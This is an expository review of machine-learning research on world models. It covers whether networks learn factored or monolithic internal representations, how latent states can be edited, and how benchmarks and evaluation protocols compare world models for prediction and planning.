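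Another method compares the directions in which the activations move when different factors change. In the earlier model that stored block A's position and the lamp's brightness in rotated form, raising $A$ by 1 moves the activations by $(0.71, -0.71)$, and raising $L$ by 1 moves them by $(0.71, 0.71)$. These directions are perpendicular, so an engineer can add a multiple of the first vector to change the represented position of the block without changing the represented brightness of the lamp, even though neither stored number represents the block's position alone.

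A factor that needs several directions occupies a subspace. If the $k$ columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning one factor's subspace, and those of $V$ do the same for another factor, a common measure of overlap is

$$\frac{1}{k}\,\lVert U^{\top} V \rVert_F^2$$

where the double bars mean the sum of the squared entries. It is 0 for perpendicular subspaces, 1 for identical ones and 0.5 for two single directions 45 degrees apart. Low overlap is evidence of a factored state, though not of separate mechanisms.

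To test whether the network uses the information, researchers change the activations and check whether its behaviour changes as expected. They need controls because almost any large change will disturb a network's output. These are typically a random change of the same size and a change meant for a different object. A successful edit does not show that the network stores the information only there, and an edit may fail because the network holds a second copy elsewhere. Editing the model is also different from intervening on its environment.

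### Independent factors in separate subspaces

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) measured subspaces in networks trained on artificial data with known parts. Five hidden processes ran in parallel, and each produced one symbol per step. Three had three possible symbols and two had four, which gives $3^3 \times 4^2 = 432$ combinations. Each combination became a single numbered token. A transformer learned to predict the next token, and nothing in the data indicated that a token stood for five symbols.

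To predict well, the network must keep track of what the tokens so far reveal about the hidden processes. Take five factors with three states each. A joint representation gives a probability to every combination of states. There are $3^5 = 243$ of these, and their probabilities add up to 1, so the representation varies in 242 dimensions. A factored representation keeps three probabilities for each factor. These also add up to 1, which leaves two dimensions per factor:

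$$3^5 - 1 = 242 \qquad\text{against}\qquad 5 \times (3 - 1) = 10$$

(Two of the five processes in the experiment were of a more general kind that has no finite set of hidden states, but each still needed two dimensions, so the totals are the same.)

The ten numbers are enough if the factors are independent given the tokens seen so far. The probability of any combination is then the product of the separate probabilities. Shai and colleagues prove that this remains true after each new token $x$ if its effect on the probabilities splits into one operation per factor:

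$$T^{(x)} = T_1^{(x)} \otimes T_2^{(x)} \otimes \dots \otimes T_5^{(x)}$$

Before training, it took about 100 dimensions to account for 95% of the variance in the network's activations, and after training it took 11. By this measure, a factored representation should need 10 dimensions and a joint one should need 135. The main network had 120 dimensions, too few for the full joint representation, but networks with up to 480 dimensions gave similar results.

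Shai and colleagues found each factor's subspace by varying the symbols from one process and holding the others fixed. The dimensions of the five subspaces added up to 14, but the combined subspace had 12, so the five were nearly but not exactly perpendicular. For all ten pairs of factors, the overlap between their two main directions fell markedly during training. The separation was already present in the vectors the network assigns to tokens before any further processing. These vectors varied in about 12 dimensions, the number needed to represent five separate symbols (two for each three-symbol process and three for each four-symbol process).

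Shai and colleagues then made the factors depend on one another. In one experiment, the processes formed a chain in which the symbols from earlier processes affected how later ones behaved. The tokens reveal those symbols, so the network could still track each factor separately, and it again used about ten dimensions.

In another experiment they replaced some tokens with random ones, which makes a factored representation lose information. Suppose two hidden bits are each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Half the time a report gives the correct values of both bits, and otherwise it gives one of the four combinations at random. After a report of "1, 1", each bit is 1 with probability 0.75. Multiplying the two probabilities gives about 0.56, but the true probability that both bits are 1 is 0.625, because the report tends to be right about both or wrong about both.

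Shai and colleagues tested noise levels of up to 50% random tokens. At every level, the networks came to use only about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed there when there was little noise, but with more noise they gradually used more dimensions and recovered the lost information. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers are biased towards factored representations. A simpler explanation for the early phase may be that training finds the separate probabilities first because they provide most of the possible improvement in prediction. Small recurrent networks also used about ten dimensions, though somewhat larger ones used 16.

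This is good evidence that ordinary training can produce a factored state. One could test whether the network also has separate mechanisms by editing one factor's subspace and checking whether only the predictions about that factor change.

### A small point of entry into a monolithic model

In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) edited the hidden state of a recurrent world model that predicted how two discs move and collide in a simulated arena. The state consisted of 192 numbers and was not divided into parts. The training data included trajectories in which one disc's horizontal or vertical velocity suddenly changed.

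Liu and Chen wanted to produce the same effect by changing the hidden state directly. In 1,024 training cases, they subtracted the hidden state without the velocity change from the hidden state with it, and found the $r$ directions that best captured these differences. For each new case, a linear formula used the discs' current positions and velocities and the desired change to calculate how far to move along each direction. With the directions as the columns of $U_r$ and the distances in $c$, the edited state is

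$$z^* = z + U_r c$$

They made this edit once, then let the model run for 12 steps without any new observations or corrections.

One or two directions were too few, and four was the smallest number tested that worked. Liu and Chen then repeated the procedure, without changing it, on three newly trained models. The table shows the fraction of cases that met all the criteria.

| Model | Trajectories without collisions | Trajectories with collisions |
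|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

The first two models passed, which met the target of two out of three that Liu and Chen had set in advance. The third fell short on trajectories without collisions. Random edits of the same size failed on all three models. Making no edit, editing for the wrong disc or editing for the wrong time also failed. The same four directions worked for changing both velocity components of a disc at once. In models that had never trained on such double changes, the edit succeeded in about 90% of cases, compared with 97% when the model received the new velocities through its normal input.

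Liu and Chen do not claim that each of the four directions represents one of the two discs' four velocity components. The directions do not form a module either, since by their estimate 97% to 98% of the effect of an edit moves into the rest of the hidden state after a single step.

The method did not work for positions. Without controls, the position edits would have looked successful, because the edited model passed the basic test of its predictions. But a model with a random edit and one with no edit passed it too.

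### Taxi routes that fail after a detour

Other studies found networks that perform very well but seem to have learned little about the structure of their environment. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, each given as a start, a destination and a list of turns. They trained one network on shortest routes and another on random walks through the streets.

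Both networks did very well on the usual tests. Nearly all their predicted turns were legal. A linear probe identified the taxi's current intersection 91% of the time in the network trained on shortest routes and 99% in the other, compared with 10% in an untrained network.

However, legal moves can be weak evidence of a world model. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, but its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. They therefore used a stricter test, which checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after two partial routes that have reached the same intersection and have the same destination. On this test, where a perfect score is 1, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and the one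 trained on random walks scored 0.50.

They also replaced some of the networks' turns with random legal ones. The table shows the fraction of rides that were still valid.

| Turns replaced | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1% | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| 75% | 0.00 | 0.74 |

The results for Othello were similar. With 10% of moves replaced, a network trained on championship games completed 5% of games legally, while one trained on synthetic games completed 97%.

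### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a transformer learned to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. To see whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation, the researchers trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which should be

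$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

They then searched for the formula that best described the network's predicted forces. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all nonsensical. One used only the mass of one body and ignored distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time, so the search itself worked.

A network can predict orbits without the force law because planets follow ellipses, as Kepler discovered before Newton. But predicting how an orbit would change under an intervention, such as doubling the sun's mass, requires something like Newton's law, because an ellipse fitted to past positions is not enough.

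*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure partly to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own randomly initialised vector, so the vectors for neighbouring positions started out unrelated. Even after training, a linear readout from these vectors recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of only about 0.86. The force depends on distance, which is hard to calculate from such a distorted representation of position.

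Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs to make the network less sensitive to its own errors. With a long history of positions, the network learned to fit ellipses. When they limited it to the most recent positions, it developed representations of force. A standard approximation suggests why. If $a_t$ is the acceleration due to gravity, then

$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + (\Delta t)^2 a_t$$

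A network given only the last two positions has to calculate something equivalent to $a_t$, while one given a long history can continue the ellipse. The original failure therefore seems to come from the inputs and training rather than from a general limit of transformers.

### The same picture from two different networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that a network can perform well even when its representations are badly organised. They call a representation fractured if it stores one concept as several disconnected pieces, and entangled if things that should be independent affect each other. In the blocks example, a fractured model might have one rule for block B in bright light and another in dim light, so an engineer who wanted the model to treat B as glued down would have to change both. If the model was also entangled,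 those changes might alter its predictions about the lamp.

Kumar and colleagues' main example is a pair of small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes the coordinates of a pixel and outputs its colour. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, to train the second to copy that picture.

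In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and some individual weights control meaningful features such as how far the mouth opens. In the trained copy, symmetry appears only at the final layer, and changing any single weight distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues tested whether the copy is well organised but stores its features in rotated form, like the block and the lamp. They examined other combinations of neurons and changed many weights at once in random directions, and the copy still looked disorganised.

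The experiment shows clearly that two networks can produce the same output in very different ways. It is weaker evidence about large models, since each of these networks draws only one picture. Kumar and colleagues also cite a very small test of an old large language model, GPT-3, which correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but got the same sum wrong every time with chickens, ducks and geese.

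### How both sets of results can be right

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) provide the best evidence for reconciling these results. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, they re-examined the taxi network trained on random walks and found an accurate map inside it. For each intersection, they averaged the activations there and subtracted the overall average. With the resulting vectors, they could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy.

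They also showed that the network uses this map. They placed the taxi at an intersection $X$, one turn from its destination, and chose another intersection $T$ from which a different turn leads to the same place. They then changed the activations to

$$h^* = h + 1.5\,u_T - 1.5\,u_X$$

where $u_T$ and $u_X$ are the vectors for the two intersections. The network chose the right turn for $T$ in 93% of 200 cases. It did so in none of them without the edit, and in 8% when the edit used random intersections.

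The network still makes mistakes because its representation of its position on the map is sometimes wrong. It stores about 4,500 intersections in a space of 1,600 dimensions, with most of the variation in 244 of them, so the intersections' vectors overlap and a signal for one partly activates others. Long rides that are still far from their destination are rare in training, and on these rides the signal for the true intersection weakens and the signal for a wrong one can become dominant. Beckmann and colleagues partly corrected the problem by repeatedly adding the correct intersection's vector, which raised success on a severe detour test from 63% to 72% and the score for accepting the same continuations from 0.52 to 0.69.

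In the network trained on shortest routes, by contrast, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy, and the network never succeeded on the detour test. The conclusion that Vafa and colleagues drew from its behaviour therefore holds. Their probe's 91% score is compatible with this because it is an average over positions in rides, so busy intersections can raise it even if the network represents most others poorly.

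Training data seem to explain much of the difference. Random walks reach the same intersection by many routes, and synthetic Othello games reach positions that good players would avoid. Shortest routes and championship games contain much less of this variety. The training objective can matter too. Beckmann and colleagues tested a network that also learned to predict its own next latent state, a method from *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025). A probe recovered 95% of the connections between intersections from this network, compared with 82% from a network of the same size trained without this objective.

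The tasks also involve different kinds of parts. Shai and colleagues' data had five factors that needed only ten dimensions, so the network had plenty of room to keep them separate. In the taxi task, the current intersection is a single factor with thousands of possible values. A network could store location and destination in separate subspaces and still confuse one location with another.

Training put much less pressure on the skull network to develop separate parts. It was trained on one fixed picture, and its loss was the same whether it stored the two halves of the skull once or twice. In the data from five processes, the same symbols recurred in hundreds of combinations, so learning each process separately helped with every combination. Kumar and colleagues also examined what happens when weights change, whereas Shai and colleagues measured activations. A network's activations can lie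 in perpendicular subspaces even if the weights that produce them are tangled.

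## How world models are compared with one another

Almost all the turns both taxi networks made were legal, but only one network coped with detours. Any ranking of world models similarly depends on the test, including details of the test that papers often leave out.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Researchers usually test a world model inside a larger system, which also includes training data, a way of choosing actions and a list of goals. If two systems differ in any of these, that difference may explain why one model scores higher.

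An information-matched control rules out differences in training data. It is a comparison model that lacks the feature being tested but is trained on exactly the same data as the method under test. For a modular model, the control would be a monolithic model trained on the same trajectories and the same labels, such as which environment each trajectory came from. Both models should also get similar amounts of computation in training and in planning.

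The planner can matter as much as the model. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), an agent reached 23% of its goals when it imagined five steps ahead and never checked the real outcome. Imagining thirty steps ahead raised this to 36% but took six times the computation. Observing the outcome and replanning after every step raised it to 52%.

Some tests use a trained policy instead of a planner. An agent trained inside a world model can learn to avoid situations that the model predicts badly, so a high return is weak evidence that the model is accurate. *WorldModelGym*, a 2026 benchmark from the AI company Reka, therefore supplies its own policy and freezes it before any world model is involved.

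How a test defines its goals can greatly change a model's score. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, rebuilt LeWorldModel and tested it on Two-Room, where a dot moves between two rooms. The original paper and its code describe different tests. The original model succeeded 84% of the time when goals were 25 frames ahead in a recorded episode and it had 50 steps to reach them, but only 14% of the time when goals were 100 frames ahead and it had 150 steps. On the same fifty episodes, changing only how the goal was constructed lowered its success from 84% to 8%.

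Singh also found that some necessary details were not in any configuration file. The original code gives LeWorldModel the actions for all five steps that each prediction covers. Singh at first supplied only one action, so the movement it implied was typically wrong by about twice the distance the dot actually moved.

After Singh fixed this and other differences, the rebuilt model reached 47 of 50 goals and the original reached 42. This only suggests that the rebuilt model is better. The results differed on five episodes, all in the rebuilt model's favour, but if the models were equally good, all five would still favour the same one in 1 of 16 such comparisons.

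Results also depend on the random seed, and Singh used only one. Planning within a room seemed to work 39 percentage points better than planning between rooms in one trained model, but 6 points worse in another.

### Four ways to score a model

Prediction error is the average distance between predicted and actual states. It takes little computation but is hard to compare across models, because one model may predict pixels and another latent vectors. *AnyGoal* (2026) handles this by measuring how much each model's error rises, in that model's own units, when the test trajectories pursue different goals from the training ones.

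Planning success is the fraction of goals an agent reaches when it uses the model to choose its actions. Behavioural fidelity is how much of its performance an agent keeps when it acts on the model's predictions instead of real observations. Researchers can also measure accuracy after a controlled change, which alters only one property of the environment.

These measures can rank the same models differently. An error of 2 in the lamp's brightness and an error of 2 in block B's position add the same amount to a model's total error, but only the error about B is likely to spoil a plan for moving B.

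Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tested this in a small grid world where an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six matter for the task, such as the agent's position and whether the door is open, and six describe distractions, such as a drifting object. Wang and colleagues took the true rules of the world and added noise to different numbers, changing where the errors fell while keeping the total about the same. Two of the resulting models differed by only 1% in total error, but the one with errors only in the distractions reached the goal 97% of the time, while the one with errors mainly in the numbers that matter reached it 37% of the time.

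They proposed weighting the errors by their importance:

$$\text{DRPE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_{j} w_j\,(\hat{s}_{t,j} - s_{t,j})^2$$

averaged over many rollouts of $H$ steps. The weight $w_j$ reflects how much changing number $j$ alone would change the value of the best policy. Across 55 models, the rank correlation with planning success was −0.84 for this measure and −0.25 for total error, where −1 would mean that lower error always went with higher success. The weights belong to the task. When one of the distracting numbers was made to determine which of two goals was safe, errors in it became costly and the ranking of models changed.

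The experiment's design partly explains the contrast, because the planner looked up the true value of each predicted state using only the six numbers that matter. Errors in predicting distractions could also mislead a planner that compares whole latent vectors, as LeWorldModel's does. Of the 55 models, 48 were the true rules with noise added. Attempts to estimate the weights without knowing the true ones did not work well.

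Singh found a similar disagreement among learned models. Of three versions of LeWorldModel, those with lower prediction error succeeded more often on nearby goals. On distant goals, the least accurate version was by far the best planner, and the other two finished farther from the goal than random actions did.

Two models can also have the same average error when only one of them distinguishes between actions. Suppose a hard push moves block B to position 6 and a soft push moves it to 4. One model predicts 7 and 5, and another predicts 5 for both. Each prediction is wrong by 1, but a planner can use only the first model to choose between the pushes. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) measures this kind of error by comparing predictions for different actions from the same starting state. Training on more varied actions reduced it on three tasks, but the effect on planning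 success was too uncertain to show a benefit.

### stable-worldmodel, step by step

Maes and colleagues built the stable-worldmodel software to remove accidental differences between experiments. They had found, for instance, that two earlier projects' versions of Two-Room differed in well over a hundred places. They presented the first version of the software in February 2026, and *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) described a larger one in May.

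In February, Maes and colleagues called the software "modular, tested, and documented". Here "modular" means that a researcher can swap the planner or the environment without rewriting the rest. The word does not describe the models' representations, and none of the world models they compared has a separate component for each object.

A comparison begins with data collection. The researcher runs a policy, such as an expert or random one, in an environment, and the software records what happens. The environments include Atari games, simulated robots and Push-T, where a T-shaped block has to line up with a target.

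The researcher then trains a new model or one of the baselines. DINO-WM, PLDM and LeWorldModel predict latent states, and a planner chooses the actions. TD-MPC2 also predicts rewards and values. GCBC has no world model and learns to imitate an expert, given a goal.

For each test, the software takes a starting image and a goal image from the same recording, 25 steps apart, so the goal is known to be reachable. The agent has 50 steps to get there. The standard planner, called the cross-entropy method, works as follows:

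1. Draw 300 random action sequences and use the world model to predict where each one leads.
2. Keep the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, which roughly means those that come closest to the goal.
3. Draw 300 new sequences resembling those 30, and repeat for 30 rounds in all.

One plan therefore takes 9,000 imagined rollouts. The table shows success rates when the test resembled the training data.

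| Method | Push-T | Moving a cube |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 94% | 72% |
| DINO-WM | 92% | 86% |
| PLDM | 78% | 62% |
| GCBC (no world model) | 75% | 84% |
| TD-MPC2 | 12% | 4% |

LeWorldModel led on Push-T by only one episode out of 50, and DINO-WM did clearly better on the cube task. Goal-conditioned behavioral cloning (GCBC), which has no world model, beat three of the four world models on the cube task, so a high success rate does not require a world model. TD-MPC2 did badly because it had to learn from fixed recordings. It performed well on other tasks when it could keep collecting data.

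The software can also change one factor of variation, such as a colour, a size or the strength of friction, and hold it fixed for a whole episode. Maes and colleagues tested several of these changes on Push-T. Success was lower than in the previous table even with nothing changed, because the starts and goals came from a random policy's trajectories.

| Property changed | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
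|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20% |
| Background colour | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Agent's colour | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Block's colour | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Agent's size | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Agent's shape | 26% | 52% | 18% |
| Block's shape | 12% | 14% | 8% |
| Target's position | 32% | 18% | 4% |

Changing the background colour cut the success rate from 51% to 6% for both LeWorldModel and PLDM, even though the colour has no effect on how the block moves. LeWorldModel did better with green backgrounds, perhaps because the usual target is green. Changing the agent's shape roughly halved LeWorldModel's success rate but did not affect PLDM's.

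DINO-WM's results in altered environments depend heavily on the baseline. In February, Maes and colleagues listed them next to its 94% success on expert data, so every change seemed to cause a large drop. The May table lists the same scores next to 20%, its success in the unaltered environment with a random policy's starts and goals. Compared with that, changing the colour of the agent or the block made almost no difference. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from the switch to a random policy's starts and goals. Even the 20% is uncertain, since DINO-WM reached 12% of such goals in the February test.

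Prediction error was again a poor indicator of whether a plan would succeed. In 256 episodes at each of four levels of distribution shift, the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped.

The software can change mass and friction in some environments, but the single-property results cover neither. They therefore mainly test whether a model copes with unfamiliar images and shapes, and are weaker evidence of whether it can replace one physical rule and keep the others.

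### Acting on imagined frames

A planner can exploit a model's errors, as the controller in Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom experiment did. Planning also requires a way to score predicted states, and a video generator that outputs only pixels may not have one. WorldModelGym avoids both problems by running the model and the real environment side by side.

Reka first lets the frozen policy play normally and records its average return, $R_1$. The policy then plays again without seeing the real environment. At each step, it chooses an action based on the model's predicted frame. The real environment carries out that action and pays the real reward, while the model receives the same action and predicts the next frame. If the average real return is now $R_2$, the score is

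$$\text{return retention} = \frac{R_2}{R_1}$$

A policy that earns 500 points normally and 400 when given only the model's predictions has a retention of 0.8. If the model places block B one unit too far left, the policy may push in the wrong place and earn less real reward. Errors about the lamp don't reduce the reward if the policy's actions don't depend on the lamp.

When the environment is random, even a perfect model may predict a different outcome from the one that occurs. The benchmark therefore gives the model the real observations at fixed intervals so that it can correct its state. This test needs one prediction per step, while a planner uses roughly 10,000 imagined rollouts per decision. The benchmark has 125 tasks, including 49 Atari games and 50 robot manipulation tasks.

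Using one policy makes the comparison consistent but narrow. A model that predicts only the consequences of actions this policy takes, like the restricted models that Baltieri and colleagues describe, could score perfectly and still be wrong about every other action.

*WorldFailBench* (2026) tests whether a policy makes the same type of mistake at the same stage in the model as in a reference environment. It runs the policy separately in each, from matching starting conditions. Unlike in WorldModelGym, the two runs can diverge because the policy chooses its actions separately in each run.

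### Taking perception out of the comparison

A model that starts from images can fail because it misreads the scene or because it has learned the wrong rules. Some benchmarks rule out the first cause by giving the model the true state. *SmallWorlds* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compares four architectures this way, including a Transformer and a recurrent model, in six kinds of environment with precisely controlled rules.

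*AutoWorldModel-Bench* (2026) compares AI coding agents, though it also supplies the true state of every entity in eight games. Each agent receives a simple starter model and a fixed computing budget, then repeatedly edits and retrains the model. Codex-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 improved the starter model in 63 of 64 sessions. In 91% of sessions, the best edit was a substantial change, such as a new training objective or architecture, rather than just an adjusted setting.

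This is good evidence that coding agents can improve world models on a fixed benchmark. It does not show that modular designs are better, since an agent can raise the score with any design. But the entity data would suit an experiment on separate mechanisms, because the state is already divided into parts.

### When errors about one property depend on another

If a model represents colour and speed separately, painting a ball blue should not change its answer about how fast the ball moves. *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (Gao, Pi and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a benchmark called WM-ABench. The paper reports 517 controlled experiments on 11 vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. The questions covered 23 skills, from judging size to predicting a collision, and used scenes from six simulators.

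One method of comparing world models is to change one property of a scene and keep the others fixed. For questions about what happens next, the wrong answers are images generated by simulating a different action or starting state, so they look realistic and a model cannot rule them out by appearance alone.

To measure how much one property affects answers about another, they compared accuracy across $N$ versions of the same question:

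$$\text{s-RE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\bar{p}-p_i}{\bar{p}}\right|$$

Here $p_i$ is the accuracy on version $i$ (for example, blue objects), and $\bar{p}$ is the average over all versions. If a model judges speed correctly 60% of the time for red balls, 50% for green and 40% for blue, the average is 50%, the relative deviations are 20%, 0% and 20%, and the score is about 13%. A model whose accuracy did not depend on colour would score zero.

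Colour and shape had the widest effects. In object counting, the colour score ranged from 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 17% for Qwen2.5-VL. The models also tended to judge blue objects as faster than green ones.

Random variation also raises the score, so a small score may not reflect a real effect. With 100 questions per colour and a true accuracy of 50% on each colour, chance alone would produce a score of about 8%. WM-ABench has over 100,000 questions, so its largest effects are unlikely to be noise, but some of those below 5% could be.

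The models' rules also seemed to depend on the setting. Qwen2-VL correctly predicted the result of dropping an object 95% of the time in one simulator and 59% in another. Misreading the scene was not the main problem. When Gao and colleagues counted only cases where the models had answered every relevant question about the scene correctly, accuracy at predicting collisions, slides and drops changed by less than four percentage points.

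The tested models, which also included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The method is still useful because it can detect dependence between properties without access to a model's internal state, but it cannot identify the cause. For example, a model might store colour and speed separately but see blue objects less clearly against a particular background.

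### Exploring first and answering questions later

Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, proposed a test protocol called WorldTest. An agent first explores an environment freely, without any reward, and can reset it as often as it likes. It then faces a changed version with a definite objective. If $\mathcal{M}$ is the original environment and $\xi$ stands for details hidden from the agent, the protocol applies a function

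$$\tau(\mathcal{M}, \xi) = (\mathcal{M}', R, H)$$

which produces the changed environment $\mathcal{M}'$, a scoring rule $R$ and a time limit $H$. The agent knows the type of task before exploring, but not the details. It might know that a rule will change, for example, but not which rule or when.

AutumnBench applies this protocol to 43 small grid worlds with three tasks each, 129 in all. In one task, the agent sees a partly hidden sequence of events and chooses the missing part of the last frame from six options. In another, a rule changes while the agent is acting, and the agent has to report when. It gets partial credit for reporting late and none for reporting early. In the third, the agent plans a sequence of actions that produces a target pattern.

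Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five language models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People did better on every type of task, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret. The human score was the 80th percentile of 20 attempts at each problem, so a problem that only five people solved could count as solved, while each model had one attempt. Newer models may also have narrowed the gap.

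The differences in exploration are more informative. Resets and waiting each made up about 12.5% of people's distinct actions, but together they made up less than 7% of every model's. People also tended to repeat similar actions after a reset, as someone would when checking a hypothesis. Some models detected that new observations contradicted the rules they had learned, but kept using those rules.

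### Which tests bear on separable parts

Most of these tests would give a monolithic model the same score as a modular one that made the same predictions. WorldModelGym and WorldTest were built this way to compare systems of any design. Planning success in stable-worldmodel and prediction error in AutoWorldModel-Bench don't distinguish the two kinds of model either. If a modular model did well on any of these tests, its score alone would not show that modularity was the reason.

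AutumnBench's task of detecting a changed rule looks closer to a test of modularity, although a monolithic model can also detect the change from a sudden rise in its prediction error. Separate mechanisms would matter more if the agent had to identify which rule changed, relearn it from a few examples and keep using the others.

The most relevant results come from tests that isolate one property. WM-ABench measures whether irrelevant properties affect a model's answers, stable-worldmodel changes properties one at a time, and Wang and colleagues measure error separately for each part of the state. But these tests detect benefits that separation should bring, which other methods can also produce. For example, a monolithic model trained with many background colours might learn to ignore the background.

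A more direct experiment would change the mass of one object, give a modular model and its information-matched control the same few new trajectories, and measure their errors for every object. If only the modular model learned the effect of the new mass without getting worse at predicting the other objects, that would be good evidence that separation helped. CLEVRER, which asks questions about videos of collisions, and CausalWorld, a set of robot tasks with adjustable properties, come closer to testing interventions this way.

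## Experiments on whether separation improves interventional prediction

A fair test of separation would change only how a model is divided into parts, not its data or training objective, and measure how well it predicts the effects of interventions. Three studies from 2026 each carry out part of this test. Causal-JEPA keeps a model's slots and changes its training objective, Do-JEPA adds simulated interventions to the training data, and CausalCompose gives language-model agents information about how their tools affect one another.

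### Hiding whole objects during training

A model with one slot per object can still predict each object mostly from its own past. If blocks usually slide freely, continuing block B's recent motion predicts B well in almost every frame, so the model gains little by learning how block A affects B. *Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) removed this shortcut by hiding some of the objects.

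They start from slots that a frozen, pretrained encoder computes for several past frames. For each training clip they pick a few objects and replace those objects' slots in every past frame except the earliest. If $z_{t_0}^i$ is object $i$'s slot in the earliest frame, the replacement at time $\tau$ is

$$\tilde z_\tau^i = \phi(z_{t_0}^i) + e_\tau$$

where $\phi$ is a learned linear map and $e_\tau$ encodes the time. The slots have no fixed order, so without the earliest one the model could not tell which object was missing. A Transformer receives these replacements and the remaining slots, along with any actions, and predicts both the hidden past slots and all the future ones:

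$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\text{hidden past slots}} \lVert \hat z_\tau^i - z_\tau^i \rVert^2 \; + \sum_{\text{future slots}} \lVert \hat z_\tau^i - z_\tau^i \rVert^2$$

Suppose a clip shows A hitting B, and training hides B after the first frame. The model can't extrapolate B's motion from B's recent positions, so it has to infer it from A's motion. If A slows abruptly at position 4, B was probably at 5 and has started to move. At test time the model receives every past slot and predicts only future ones.

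Nam and colleagues tested this on CLEVRER, a set of questions about synthetic videos of colliding objects. Some questions are counterfactual, such as whether two objects would still have collided if a third had been absent. Each world model extended the 128-frame videos to 160 frames, and a separate network called ALOE learned to answer questions from the resulting slots. The table gives accuracy on the counterfactual questions for two slot encoders, VideoSAUR and SAVi. Every model used seven slots.

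| Slots hidden during training | With VideoSAUR | With SAVi |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.68% | 41.10% |
| 1 | 49.67% | 43.13% |
| 2 | 50.25% | 60.19% |
| 3 | 63.60% | 43.77% |
| 4 | 68.81% | 34.06% |

Within each column, every row uses the same slots and architecture, so having slots was not enough to produce the higher scores. But the benefit of hiding slots depended heavily on the encoder. With SAVi, hiding two slots worked best, and hiding four was worse than hiding none.

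The scoring makes the gain look larger than it is on single options. A counterfactual question offers several options, and an answer counts only if the network classifies all of them correctly. On single options, accuracy with VideoSAUR rose from 79.53% to 88.67%. If every question had three options and errors were independent, about 50% and 70% of questions would be correct, close to what Nam and colleagues report.

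The questions also test the world model only indirectly. In this experiment, the world model predicts how the actual video continues but never simulates a scene with an object removed, so ALOE has to infer from the predicted slots what would have happened without that object. Hiding objects evidently made these slots more useful for such questions.

### What "causal" means in Causal-JEPA

Nam and colleagues explain that "causal" in the method's name means that future states depend on past ones in the model's predictions, and that this dependence stays stable when objects are hidden. They do not claim that the method identifies causes.

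Their theorem shows why the distinction matters. For a hidden object $i$, let $\mathcal{N}_t(i)$ be a smallest set of the remaining variables that contains all the available information about it. The best prediction is then

$$\hat z_t^i = \mathbb{E}\big[z_t^i \mid \mathcal{N}_t(i)\big]$$

and a model that ignores this information will have a larger error. The theorem is about prediction, so $\mathcal{N}_t(i)$ can include variables that have no influence on the object. Take the rig where one switch starts the motor and turns up the lamp. Hiding the motor's slot would train the model to infer the motor's state from the lamp, and that inference fails when a technician turns up the lamp by hand. The set can even include effects of the hidden object, because the Transformer fills in past slots using later frames as well as earlier ones.

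Nam and colleagues acknowledge that hidden common causes can have this effect. They did not check the learned dependencies against data with a known causal graph, and they leave that check to future work.

### Planning with one percent of the features

Nam and colleagues compared Causal-JEPA with DINO-WM, which predicts image patches, on the block-pushing task Push-T. All models in this table start from frozen DINOv2 features.

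| Model | Input per time step | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 196 vectors of 384 numbers | 91.33% |
| DINO-WM's predictor, with slots | 6 vectors of 128 numbers | 60.67% |
| Causal-JEPA without hidden objects | 6 vectors of 128 numbers | 76.00% |
| Causal-JEPA, one object hidden | 6 vectors of 128 numbers | 88.67% |

Causal-JEPA planned about as well as DINO-WM with about 1% as many input numbers (768 instead of 75,264). It took 673 seconds to plan for 50 episodes on one GPU, compared with 5,763 seconds for DINO-WM.

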